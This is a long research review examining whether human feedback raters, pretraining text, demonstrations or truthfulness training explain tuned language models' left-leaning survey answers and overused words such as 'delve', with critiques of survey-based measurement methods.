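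The survey also leaves out most of the raters' countries. All 60 groups consist of people living in the United States, while only three of the 18 raters who gave a nationality were American. The respondents most like the foreign raters are those who are not US citizens. Non-citizens matched davinci slightly better than citizens did, by 0.007, and text-davinci-003 by 0.005, but they matched text-davinci-002 worse. Tuning therefore brought the model no closer to them relative to citizens. The income groups may also be a poor match for the raters. OpenAI did not ask about income, and it seems unlikely that many freelancers in Manila or Dhaka lived in households earning over $100,000.

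How well a model's opinions match those of a religious group can depend on the order of the answer options. Santurkar and colleagues reported that OpenAI's tuned models matched Buddhists, Muslims and Hindus poorly, which would be odd if Bangladeshi raters, most of whom were probably Muslim, had influenced the models. But when the researchers shuffled the answer options, Hindus went from the worst match for text-davinci-002 among 12 religious groups to tied for the best. The poor match came from the order of the options, so it isn't evidence for or against the raters' influence.

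Santurkar and colleagues also looked for a resemblance between the models and their raters only after measuring the models, and they had 12 demographic traits to choose from. The remaining evidence is a match on education and perhaps one on politics, which can't be checked because nobody asked the raters about their politics.

### Opinions around the world, and more or less RLHF

Anthropic's raters offer a slightly better test because most came from one part of the world. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, tested an Anthropic model trained with RLHF and constitutional AI. They describe its raters as mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly match the US census. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey.

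They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it ignores the order of the options, so "agree" and "strongly disagree" are equally far from "strongly agree".

The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. One would expect this pattern from North American raters, but also from training text that was mostly in English, and neither explanation obviously accounts for the South American countries. Durmus and colleagues suggest that both the text and the feedback contributed, but did not try to separate their effects.

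On some questions, the model also put nearly all its probability on one answer. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the strong economy a probability of 1.35%. In the polls, 41.2% of Americans chose the economy, as did 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians. The model was therefore closer to Americans than to Russians on this question, but far from the responses in all three countries.

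Durmus and colleagues then asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer. When asked directly about sex between unmarried adults, the model called it morally unacceptable 0.8% of the time, compared with about 31% of both Americans and Russians. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model called it unacceptable 73.9% of the time. Translating the questions into Russian did not make the model's answers more like those of Russians. A model can evidently produce a caricature of a group's opinions on request, whether or not that group had any part in its tuning.

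If raters' preferences push a model's opinions in one direction, more feedback training should push them further, at least up to a point. Perez, Ringer and colleagues tested this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), using questions written by a language model. Durmus and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the amount of RLHF can significantly change a model's political preferences, and Santurkar and colleagues cite its finding of left-leaning answers on subjects such as gun rights.

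Yet when Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF, they were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. The two results need not conflict, since one concerns the direction of a model's answers and the other their similarity to the answers of whole countries. A model can move to the left on gun control without coming any closer to the average Canadian or any further from the average American, because a national average includes people on both sides. Still, if North American raters had strongly influenced the model's opinions, its similarity to North America should have increased, and the experiment did not find such an increase.

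### Newer models

Later studies have mostly confirmed that tuned models lean to the left. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) compares base and tuned models from three openly available families and reports that tuning moved all three significantly to the left. The base models scored near the centre, but their answers were poorer and their estimated positions are uncertain. The size of the lean also depended on the questionnaire, and most of the tuned models scored differently on the study's two questionnaires.

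*PoliticsBench* (2026) uses multi-turn role-play in 20 scenarios instead of a questionnaire. On a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39. The exception, xAI's Grok, averaged −7.81, which was not significantly different from zero. No model's score changed by more than 8.5 points between the first and last stages of a conversation. The quirks of any one pool of raters can't easily explain why companies with different raters ended up with similar models, but the pools may share a leaning, and the companies may share training methods or text.

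Companies differ more on international politics. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) tests seven families of models for preferences between countries, and six of the seven base models were nearly neutral. The preferences appeared after the later stages of training, and in six families their direction followed the company's country. The base model of Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had log-odds of −0.15 for favouring China, not significantly different from neutral, although its training text was largely Chinese. Alibaba's tuned version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of China.

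GLM 4 was the exception, because its base model had strong preferences and later training weakened them. The study's title blames "the humans", but a company chooses its instructions and demonstrations as well as its raters, and comparing base and tuned models cannot separate the effects of the three.

The collapse to one answer has also persisted. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of base and tuned models on 59 of Pew's questions about the economy. The models answered in their own words, as interview participants, and another language model sorted the answers into Pew's categories. Some prompts gave no demographic information, and others told the model to answer as, for example, a Republican or a Protestant.

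The base models were closer to the real answers in every comparison. The table converts the average errors to the OpinionQA score.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 25% on each option | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Two of the three tuned models did worse than an even spread, and the third did about as well. The tuned models also exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their true size.

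But when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the models to predict the percentages in the poll, the tuned versions generally did better than the base versions. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) found something similar with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 84 questions about American policy. When the model was asked 20 times to answer as one member of a group, its answers varied far too little. Asking it once for the group's percentages gave a result closer to the real poll in 77% of cases. So a tuned model can have information about the range of people's opinions that its own answers do not show.

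Pew Research Center tested whether AI models could replace its survey respondents by simulating a counterpart for each real panelist (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). In one poll of 6,700 people, the average error was 11.4 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (Pew Research Center, *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model*, 2026). All of GPT-5.1's simulated Americans were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 69% of real respondents and 70% of Claude's simulated ones.

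Claude's simulated survey answers were also too uniform on some questions. According to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of its simulated Americans believed that China benefits more than the United States from their trade, 56 points above the real share. Claude also tended to avoid the ends of a scale. None of its simulated respondents thought that "honest" described Donald Trump very well, though at least one in ten real people did. Smith (2026) adds in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the simulation was especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

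These polls measure how well a model imitates other people, so they are not evidence about its default opinions. They do show that the answers depend heavily on the choice of model and are still often nearly unanimous.

### Answer order and evenly divided groups

The most damaging criticism of the method came from *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). The researchers gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, on topics such as sex, health insurance and whether the respondent had given birth in the past year. The split of real people's answers varies widely from question to question. For example, about half of Americans are female, but very few gave birth in the past year.

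The models' answers depended more on the option labels than on the questions. All the models, including the tuned ones, were biased for or against the option labelled "A" regardless of what it said, and the bias was especially strong in the smaller models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for this by averaging each model's answers over many orders of the options. The base models' answers then became almost uniform on every question. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but they were still closer to uniform than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but its answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

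A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options seems to resemble whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose a group answers 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% on a question with four options. A model with 25% on each option scores 0.93 against this group, but 0.65 against a group that answers 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. It also scores 0.65 against a group with exactly the opposite opinions (5%, 5%, 20% and 70%), because the score here reflects only how divided each group is.

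Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The groups that Santurkar and colleagues had found closest to base models (people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics) are those whose answers are spread most evenly across the options. People over 65 and widowed people, whom all the models seemed to represent poorly, have the least evenly spread answers in their categories. So the results for base models probably reveal little about whose writing the models learned from.

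Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift of OpenAI's tuned models towards liberal opinions could be an artifact too. The evidence is against this, at least for text-davinci-003. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in a random order, and the table shows some of the scores.

| Options shuffled | Democrats | Republicans | Postgraduates | Less than high school |
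|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (davinci) | 0.784 | 0.787 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Small tuned model (text-ada-001) | 0.647 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.657 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.703 | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.664 |

How evenly a group answers does not depend on the model, so if even answers made Democrats easier to match, davinci should also have scored higher against Democrats, and it did not. A poor fit to the public does not always come with a lean towards Democrats either, since text-ada-001 fits the public even worse and scores about the same for both parties. The lean of text-davinci-003 towards Democrats and the highly educated therefore looks real. However, Santurkar and colleagues used only one random order per question, and averaging over many orders would be a stronger check.

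Researchers should average the model's answers over several orders of the options and report how an even spread of answers across the options scores against each group. If the groups rank in the same order by similarity to the model as by similarity to the even spread, the ranking is not evidence of the model's opinions.

### Picking a letter and writing an answer

People seldom ask chatbots to answer multiple-choice questions; they more often ask for essays or advice, where a model's opinions show in its wording. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether results from multiple-choice tests carry over to these uses. Their method also considers only the probability a model assigns to the letters of the answer options. Across their models, those letters received at least 30% of the probability on average, and the method ignores the rest.

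The multiple-choice format also hides refusals. OpenAI's larger tuned models chose the refusal option only about 2% to 4% of the time, although developers encourage such models not to take sides on contentious issues. The models may refuse more often in free text. When Durmus and colleagues let Anthropic's model explain its answer about sex between unmarried adults, it chose "depends on the situation" and added that, as an AI system, it did not make moral judgments. A survey would record that choice as an opinion that some people hold.

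Some evidence still supports the multiple-choice results. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, base models did better than tuned ones both in written answers and in first-token probabilities, and the left-leaning results in *PoliticsBench* come from conversation. Written answers have their own problems, however, because they have to be sorted. The language model that Grief-Albert and colleagues used to sort them agreed only moderately well with a human expert, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.66.

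Averages over separate questions can also hide whether a model's opinions are correlated the way people's are. If people who support one policy usually oppose another, a model could match the level of support for each and still miss the connection. Williams and colleagues tested this on 193 questions from the World Values Survey, using two ways of making a model imitate a group. Tuning the model on Reddit posts by members of the group matched individual questions better, while telling it to play a member matched the connections between questions slightly better. Neither method reproduced the connections well.

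A pool of raters has a particular combination of opinions, for example liberal on some subjects and devout on others. A model that had taken on the raters' outlook should show the same combination, but agreement averaged over 1,498 questions is a poor test of that. A better test would ask the raters the same questions and compare their answers with the model's, including how answers to different questions are related. None of the studies above did this.

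## Checking whether the raters caused the shift in opinions

The model text-davinci-003 does seem to lean towards Democrats and graduates, but OpenAI's raters may not have caused this. A developer changes several things when turning a base model into a chatbot, and some of them could shift its political answers even if no rater had any political views.

### Rival causes

The lean may come from the text the base model was pretrained on. Base models answer survey questions so incoherently that a survey could miss their lean, and politically neutral tuning would then reveal it. Rozado (2024) raises this possibility in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* but cannot confirm it.

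Demonstrations could also have caused the shift. The developer chooses their topics, their writers and the instructions those writers follow. Sometimes the writer is another company's chatbot. Rozado suggests that ChatGPT's lean could have spread to other models this way, but doubts that this explains every model's lean.

Developers also train the model to play a character, usually a polite and careful assistant. If people who write like that online tend to be liberal, the model could pick up their opinions along with their manner. Training for truthfulness could also shift the model's opinions if accurate answers, for example about the climate, resemble one party's position.

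| Possible cause | When the lean should appear | Effect of hiring different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' opinions | When raters write demonstrations or compare answers | The lean changes with the raters |
| Pretraining text | Already in the base model, if the test can detect it | Little |
| Developer's instructions and demonstrations | When the model learns from demonstrations, or when raters follow instructions | Little, if the instructions and demonstrations stay the same |
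| Assistant character | As soon as the model learns the role, and perhaps when a base model's prompt assigns it | Little, if the new raters like the same manner |
| Training for truthfulness | When training rewards accuracy, even on subjects far from politics | Little, if the new raters are as accurate |

A model's lean should change with its raters only if their opinions caused it. Outsiders cannot swap the raters of a commercial model, but they can often find out when a lean appears.

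### Base models and the text they learn from

Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, ten times each. Most tests placed most of the chatbots left of centre, but the Nolan Test classed them as moderates. Five base models scored near the centre, about where random answers would have put them. Rozado calls the base-model result inconclusive, so the comparison doesn't establish that tuning creates the lean. Of the base models' responses, 42% were invalid, against 11% of the chatbots'. The software that sorted the answers also agreed with Rozado's own reading for only 56% of the base models' answers, compared with 93% of the chatbots'.

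Base models do better at open-ended writing than on political orientation tests. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) had models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures. He measured whether their phrases resembled those of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, which side their recommendations favoured, and how warmly they wrote about each side's politicians. Base models leaned mildly left on all three measures and scored near the centre only on orientation tests. On the combined score, every base model leaned less far left than every ordinary chatbot. Some of the lean therefore seems to predate the raters, and tuning adds to it. Incoherent text may also hide part of a base model's lean, in which case tuning adds less than it seems to.

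Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, made the comparison between base and tuned models fairer by putting real people's survey answers into the prompt, which gives even a base model examples of what an answer looks like. The results became more stable, and they still showed that tuning can change the direction of a model's bias.

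The training text also leans left. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training sets of three open models and had two language models classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the pretraining text, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. In the demonstrations for one of the models, OLMo 3, the ratio was about 6 to 1, although fewer than 3% of the demonstrations leaned either way. In a validation test, the classification missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

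Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the pretraining text with the models' own positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The correlation was 0.88 and already appeared in most of the base models. A correlation over eight issues cannot prove that the text caused the opinions. But the pretraining sets contained similar positions even though they did not overlap, which could explain why companies with different raters end up with similar chatbots.

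### The stage at which opinions change

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of four base models during tuning and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 contested topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral.

The study used two sets of demonstrations, neither meant to teach opinions about immigration. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks and answers. After training on WildChat, the smallest model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 points, all within the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, its neutral share barely changed and its supportive share rose by 15 points. The demonstrations had the same leanings. Among the examples on contested topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's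 were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied feedback training with PPO, DPO and a related method called SimPO, using two sets of comparisons, one of them from Anthropic's 2022 raters. The models' positions stayed close to where the demonstrations had put them. The preferred and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed in tone, length or wording, so the raters' choices rarely favored one position over another. InstructGPT's raters probably had limited influence on the model's opinions too, since few of the prompts they judged asked for opinions.

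Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which slightly understates them. With the other set of comparisons, UltraFeedback, the share of supportive answers on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO, more than Alpaca's demonstrations had shifted answers on immigration. But the ratings in UltraFeedback come from an AI model, so human raters did not directly cause this change.

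Feedback training can change opinions when the comparisons set one opinion against another. Bhatia and colleagues showed this by having a language model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then marking one side as preferred. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO made them much more common. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward them, because training on demonstrations had made those answers unlikely to begin with. PPO hardly changed the model's positions until the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

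Other biases keep growing after training on demonstrations. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracks a general measure of bias, not of political opinion, through the training stages of a small OLMo 3 model. The proportion of bias was 17.8% before tuning, 35.8% after demonstrations and 46.2% after DPO. It reached 51.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which uses no rater preferences.

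A researcher can also hold the base model fixed and change the tuning recipe. AlDahoul and Zaki (*From Leniency to Suspicion*, 2026) asked models whether social media posts were true and varied the job of the person posting. Meta's tuning of Llama 3.1 70B did not change how much the job mattered. Another developer tuned the same base model with an open recipe called Tülu 3, and the resulting model was slightly more suspicious of service and manual workers than of professionals. The effect is under one percentage point and concerns trust in a speaker, not politics, but it shows that two recipes can give the same base model different biases.

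AlDahoul and Zaki examined the training stages of a third model, OLMo 2 32B, whose tuning builds on the Tülu 3 recipe. Its base version could already tell the jobs apart and was slightly lenient towards lower-status workers. This leniency turned into suspicion during training on demonstrations, before any feedback training.

### Truth and the left

Raters usually have instructions to prefer true answers, so a political lean could be a by-product of their accuracy. To test this, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, without using human preferences. They started from three sizes of the Pythia base model and used four sets of facts, covering school science, claims from Wikipedia, questions that tend to elicit false answers from models, and simple facts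 written by GPT-4 and Gemini.

The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of base model and facts, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. This gap was usually wider for larger models.

Fulay and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for their result. They removed the facts that touched on politics, which made up at most about 2% of any set. They also trained a crude model that uses only short runs of words, to check whether true statements and left-leaning statements share a style. Style could explain the result for the machine-written facts, but not for the other three sets.

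They also tested three existing reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary preference data, and all three leaned left. The table shows the average reward of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones, calculated from their regression coefficients. Negative numbers mean a left lean. The two columns use different scales, so only the signs are comparable between them.

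| Topic | Existing reward models | Reward models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

If the lean came from facts that favour one side, it should be strongest where the facts are most relevant, as with climate change. But the models trained on facts leaned much further left on labour unions, which school science barely covers. This suggests that at least some of the lean was already in the base model. Pythia was trained on a collection of text called the Pile, in which Ceron and colleagues counted 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Training the same base models on a preference unrelated to truth, such as one for correct spelling, would help separate the effect of the facts from that of the base model.

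Another weakness is that GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements. If it argued one side better than the other, the reward models may have responded to the quality of the argument.

Reward models inherit values from the language models they start as. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on the same comparisons, starting some from Meta's Llama and others from Google's Gemma. Each reward model then scored single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions gave relatively more reward to words about achievement and independence, and the Gemma versions to words about love and friendship. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing.

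Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to offset the gap, and even that many did not close the gap with reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen. InstructGPT's raters supplied roughly 200,000 or more, so they may have had enough influence to override the base model on broad values like these, but they had far less influence on political questions.

### Seven reward models and the American South

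If feedback training passes raters' opinions to the chatbot, the reward model's rewards should already reflect them. Elle tested seven open reward models for this, using 493 survey questions from OpinionQA. For each question, Elle recorded the reward for each answer option separately and converted the rewards into an opinion distribution, in which an option's share is exp(reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over all the options. Elle also used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries gave feedback on chatbots' answers.

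On PRISM, the similarity between a reward model and all the respondents together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of two Pythia models from the OpenAssistant project. Similarity depended more on which reward model Elle tested than on which group of people it was compared with. But on OpinionQA the order of the groups was similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the same order. The orders matched most closely for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and much less for education (0.42), ethnicity (0.3) and citizenship (0.05).

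The best match was with people from the American South who had less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high. Santurkar and colleagues found the opposite in 2023 for OpenAI's tuned models, which were closest to the educated and well-off, but their results for base models were similar to these.

The differences in overall similarity may partly reflect the scale of the rewards, because the scale affects how rewards convert to shares. Suppose one reward model gives four options rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The shares are then 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%. If a second model's rewards are 20 times larger, its shares are 86%, 12%, 2% and less than 1%. The two models rank the options in the same order but get very different similarity scores.

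Small reward gaps would also make a reward model's opinions look most like those of the most evenly divided groups, as happened with base models. The match with poorer people and less educated Southerners could be the same artifact.

Elle lists the seven models without saying who rated the answers they learned from, but the models' sources partly show this. The paper on Beaver, from Peking University, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAssistant, which made three of the models, collected judgments from people. Starling's developers used feedback from an AI model. UltraRM comes from the makers of UltraFeedback, so it used AI ratings, but Fulay and colleagues count it among the models trained on human preferences, which suggests that it used both. The source of the ratings for the seventh model, from the LLM-Blender project, is less clear.

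Beaver and the larger Pythia model are at opposite ends of the PRISM scores, and both seem to have learned from people. Whether the raters were people or AI therefore cannot explain the range. The raters also can't easily explain the shared ranking of groups, because it would be odd if a Peking University team's raters, OpenAssistant's contributors and an AI judge all had the opinions of less educated Southerners.

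UltraRM also appears in both studies. It leaned left in the comparison by Fulay and colleagues, while Elle's seven models as a group best matched poorer and less educated Americans. The paired-statement method is the better guide to the effects of tuning, because tuning depends on the reward gap between two answers. It also avoids the problem of evenly divided groups.

Elle also tested for stereotypes and found no common pattern. Beaver and one OpenAssistant model tended to choose the stereotyped answer to questions about social groups, while the two Pythia models preferred the answer "unknown". When Elle told the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, their match with that group mostly did not improve. Because the seven models differ so much in their stereotypes, they are unlikely to share one underlying representation of Southern opinion.

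### Political direction from the company

A developer can choose a model's political leaning without using raters. After Rozado trained GPT-3.5 on about 32,000 snippets of text from conservative magazines, books and synthetic answers, it scored as right-leaning on political orientation tests. Training on about 34,000 left-leaning snippets shifted its scores to the left. The training needed modest computing power and no comparisons between answers.

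It is harder to show that a company has done this on purpose. The clearest candidate is Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. *It's the humans, not the data* found that the tuned version of Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China. The model also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one with an English-sounding name, Bretherland. Telling it to answer neutrally removed only about half of its preference for China.

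Yet Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell whether the shift was a deliberate target or a side effect of training for other goals. Three other Chinese companies' models ended up close to neutral or against China, and tuning moved one of them, Yi, slightly further against it. A national outlook shared by Chinese raters would not account for this spread. Company decisions could, and so could differences between rater pools that nobody has described.

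### What to ask of a claim about raters

To show that raters shifted a model's opinions, researchers should compare the tuned model with the exact base model it was trained from. They should test the base model in a way it can handle, such as with written answers or a prompt that includes example answers. If the base model already leans the same way, only the difference between the two needs explaining.

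The next check is to measure the model's opinions after each training stage. If a lean appears after training on demonstrations, comparisons between answers cannot have caused it, though raters may still be responsible if they wrote the demonstrations. If a lean grows during training on mathematics or code, raters did not cause that growth. Every stage changes a model in many small ways, so the shift in opinions should also be larger than the model's change on questions that ought not to matter. AlDahoul and Zaki made this comparison using the poster's star sign, favourite colour and pet.

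A similar control is to compare the model with raters who had nothing to do with its training. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models from Meta and Alibaba with people who had labelled offensive comments for a test set. The models were repeatedly closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from young men from sub-Saharan Africa. The scores were almost identical across models, which may mean that the pattern comes partly from the method. Either way, a model can resemble one group of raters more than another without having learned from either.

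Finally, the reward model and the finished chatbot (the policy) need separate tests on the same pairs of answers. If the reward model favours one side and the chatbot does not, the penalty may have limited how much the chatbot changed, or its training prompts may rarely have covered the subject. If the chatbot favours one side and the reward model does not, the cause is probably the demonstrations or the pretraining text. If both favour the same side, the researcher still needs to train a second reward model from the same starting point on unrelated comparisons, because the lean may predate the raters' judgments.

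## Finding the words a model overuses and the training stage they come from

In the open models that Bhatia and colleagues followed, opinions shifted mostly during training on demonstrations, because the comparisons rarely set one opinion against another. Vocabulary could behave differently. Any two answers differ in wording, so every comparison also favors some words over others, whether or not the rater notices them. Words are also easier to measure than opinions, since a researcher only has to count them.

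### From 26.7 million abstracts to 21 words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, describe a procedure for finding focal words, those that language models use far more often than human writers do. They counted how often each word occurred per million words in each year across 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical papers. About 7,300 words were significantly more common in 2024 than in 2020, when few people had access to a language model. The two researchers separately reviewed the words with the largest increases. They removed a word, such as "omicron", only if both thought it had an obvious explanation, and they stopped when they had 50 unexplained words.

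An unexplained rise in a word's use may have nothing to do with AI. "Mash" became ten times as common, for example, but ChatGPT is not known for overusing it. Juzek and Ward therefore took 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize each in a couple of sentences, then write a new abstract of about 200 words from the summary. This gave them 9,953 machine-written abstracts on the same subjects as the human ones. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals, and these became the focal words.

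"Delves" rose the most proportionally in PubMed, from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. "Underscores" rose from 4.5 to 45.2 and "advancements" from 12.5 to 47.2. The procedure counts each form of a word separately, so four of the 21 words are forms of "delve" and three are forms of "underscore".

The evidence of overuse is stronger for some of the 21 words than for others. ChatGPT used "delves" 183 times per million words, compared with at most 3.2 in the four human collections that Juzek and Ward checked. But it used "surpasses" only 4 times per million, or about six times in the whole sample. The word appeared 11 times per million in abstracts on arXiv, a server for papers mainly in physics, mathematics and computing. ChatGPT therefore overuses "surpasses" compared with biomedical researchers, but not with physicists and computer scientists.

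Asking a chatbot which words it overuses is unreliable. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracked 80 words supposedly typical of AI writing in the full text of articles from the publisher MDPI. Most became much more common between 2021 and 2025, but several that ChatGPT had suggested, including "moreover" and "furthermore", became less common.

### Looking for a cause

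Juzek and Ward considered these possible causes of the overuse:

- the text the base model learned from
- later training examples, such as sample dialogues
- the architecture of the network
- algorithms, such as the one that splits text into tokens
- an association between scientific writing and certain words, which a request for an abstract brings out
- human feedback
- settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are

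Several of these causes could operate at once. Outsiders can't test most of them on ChatGPT, because OpenAI has not published its training data or released the model's earlier versions. Juzek and Ward found that most of the focal words were much rarer in news text, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, which is some evidence against the first cause. They also looked for a regional variety of English that favours these words and did not find one.

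To test the effect of tuning, the researchers compared the public base version of Meta's Llama 2 with the chat version, which was further trained on demonstrations and feedback. They gave both versions the abstracts written by humans and by ChatGPT, then computed the average entropy per word, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next words. They interpret low entropy as a sign that the text does not surprise the model.

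| | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT's abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 |

Llama's base version was about equally confident on both kinds of text. The chat version was more confident on both, especially on ChatGPT's abstracts, so Meta's tuning seems to have moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style. Architecture cannot explain the difference, because the two versions share it.

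This is indirect evidence about focal words. A model can give a high probability to the wrong next word, and Juzek and Ward acknowledge that some other feature of ChatGPT's writing could account for the result. The effect also varied between models. The chat version of Llama 2 had 0.17 lower entropy on ChatGPT's abstracts than on human ones, but the difference was only 0.01 for Llama 3 and 0.08 for Llama 3.1.

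To test people's preferences directly, they then recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and showed them pairs of short abstracts about the same paper. ChatGPT had written one abstract with at least three focal words and the other with none. After exclusions, 607 ratings remained. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without focal words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17).

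While preparing the pairs, Juzek and Ward noticed that ChatGPT kept putting "delve" in the first sentence, so they analyzed the pairs where it did so separately. In these pairs, participants chose the abstract without focal words about 58% of the time. In the other pairs, they chose the abstract with focal words about 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with chatbots and avoided abstracts that used it.

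The experiment could not have settled the question. With 607 ratings, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a true preference of 52% would usually look like chance. Forcing ChatGPT to use particular words also made some abstracts worse. If an abstract has to include "surpasses" when nothing in the study surpasses anything, raters will reject it for being a worse abstract, whatever they think of the word.

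### A second attempt with Llama 3.2

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) split 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had the base and instruct (tuned) versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 write the second half. They used GPT-4o to remove repetition and stray comments from the output, then compared how often each word appeared in the two versions' text, which came to over two million words each.

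The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words and the base version 0.6 times, an increase of about 8,300%. "Firstly" rose by about 4,800% and "underscore" by about 2,800%. These percentages are very uncertain, because 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in a sample this small. The list of words that increased also includes some that reflect the subjects of the texts, such as "radar" and "theanine", an amino acid found in tea. Still, it includes 28 of the 32 words that earlier papers had identified as typical of AI. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of these significantly more often than the human authors had in the original second halves.

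For the experiment, each word received a score:

score of a word = percentage increase from base to tuned version / 1,000

An abstract's score is the sum of its words' scores. "Nuanced" scores 8.3 and "firstly" 4.8, while "of", which rose by 2%, scores 0.002. Juzek and Ward had the tuned version of Llama write 500 abstracts for each of 50 papers, using the paper's keywords. They discarded abstracts that were too long or too short, and any that contained one of the 21 original focal words, since readers had become wary of "delve". They chose 30 pairs of abstracts with the same topic and nearly the same length but very different scores. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

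Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people through Prolific from countries in the Global South where English is an official or widely used language, because AI companies often hire raters there. About 90% were in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia. Each participant saw 20 of the pairs of abstracts and a few test items. They excluded 187 people, mostly for missing instructions hidden in the text that told them to click a particular button. In 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants preferred the abstract with more of the words that tuning had promoted.

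### Checking the 52.4%

Juzek and Ward report that this preference is highly significant, based on a chi-square test (χ² = 9.4, p < 0.01). The test assumes that the 4,039 ratings are independent, but they came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. Ratings by the same person tend to be similar, as do ratings of the same pair, so they carry less information than 4,039 independent ratings would.

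Their second analysis, a mixed-effects model, is designed for this problem because it allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It estimates the overall share of choices for the word-heavy abstract at 0.524 (z = 33.20, p < 0.001). The share would be 0.5 if participants had no preference, but this z compares the estimate with zero, so it only rules out the possibility that nobody ever chose the word-heavy abstract.

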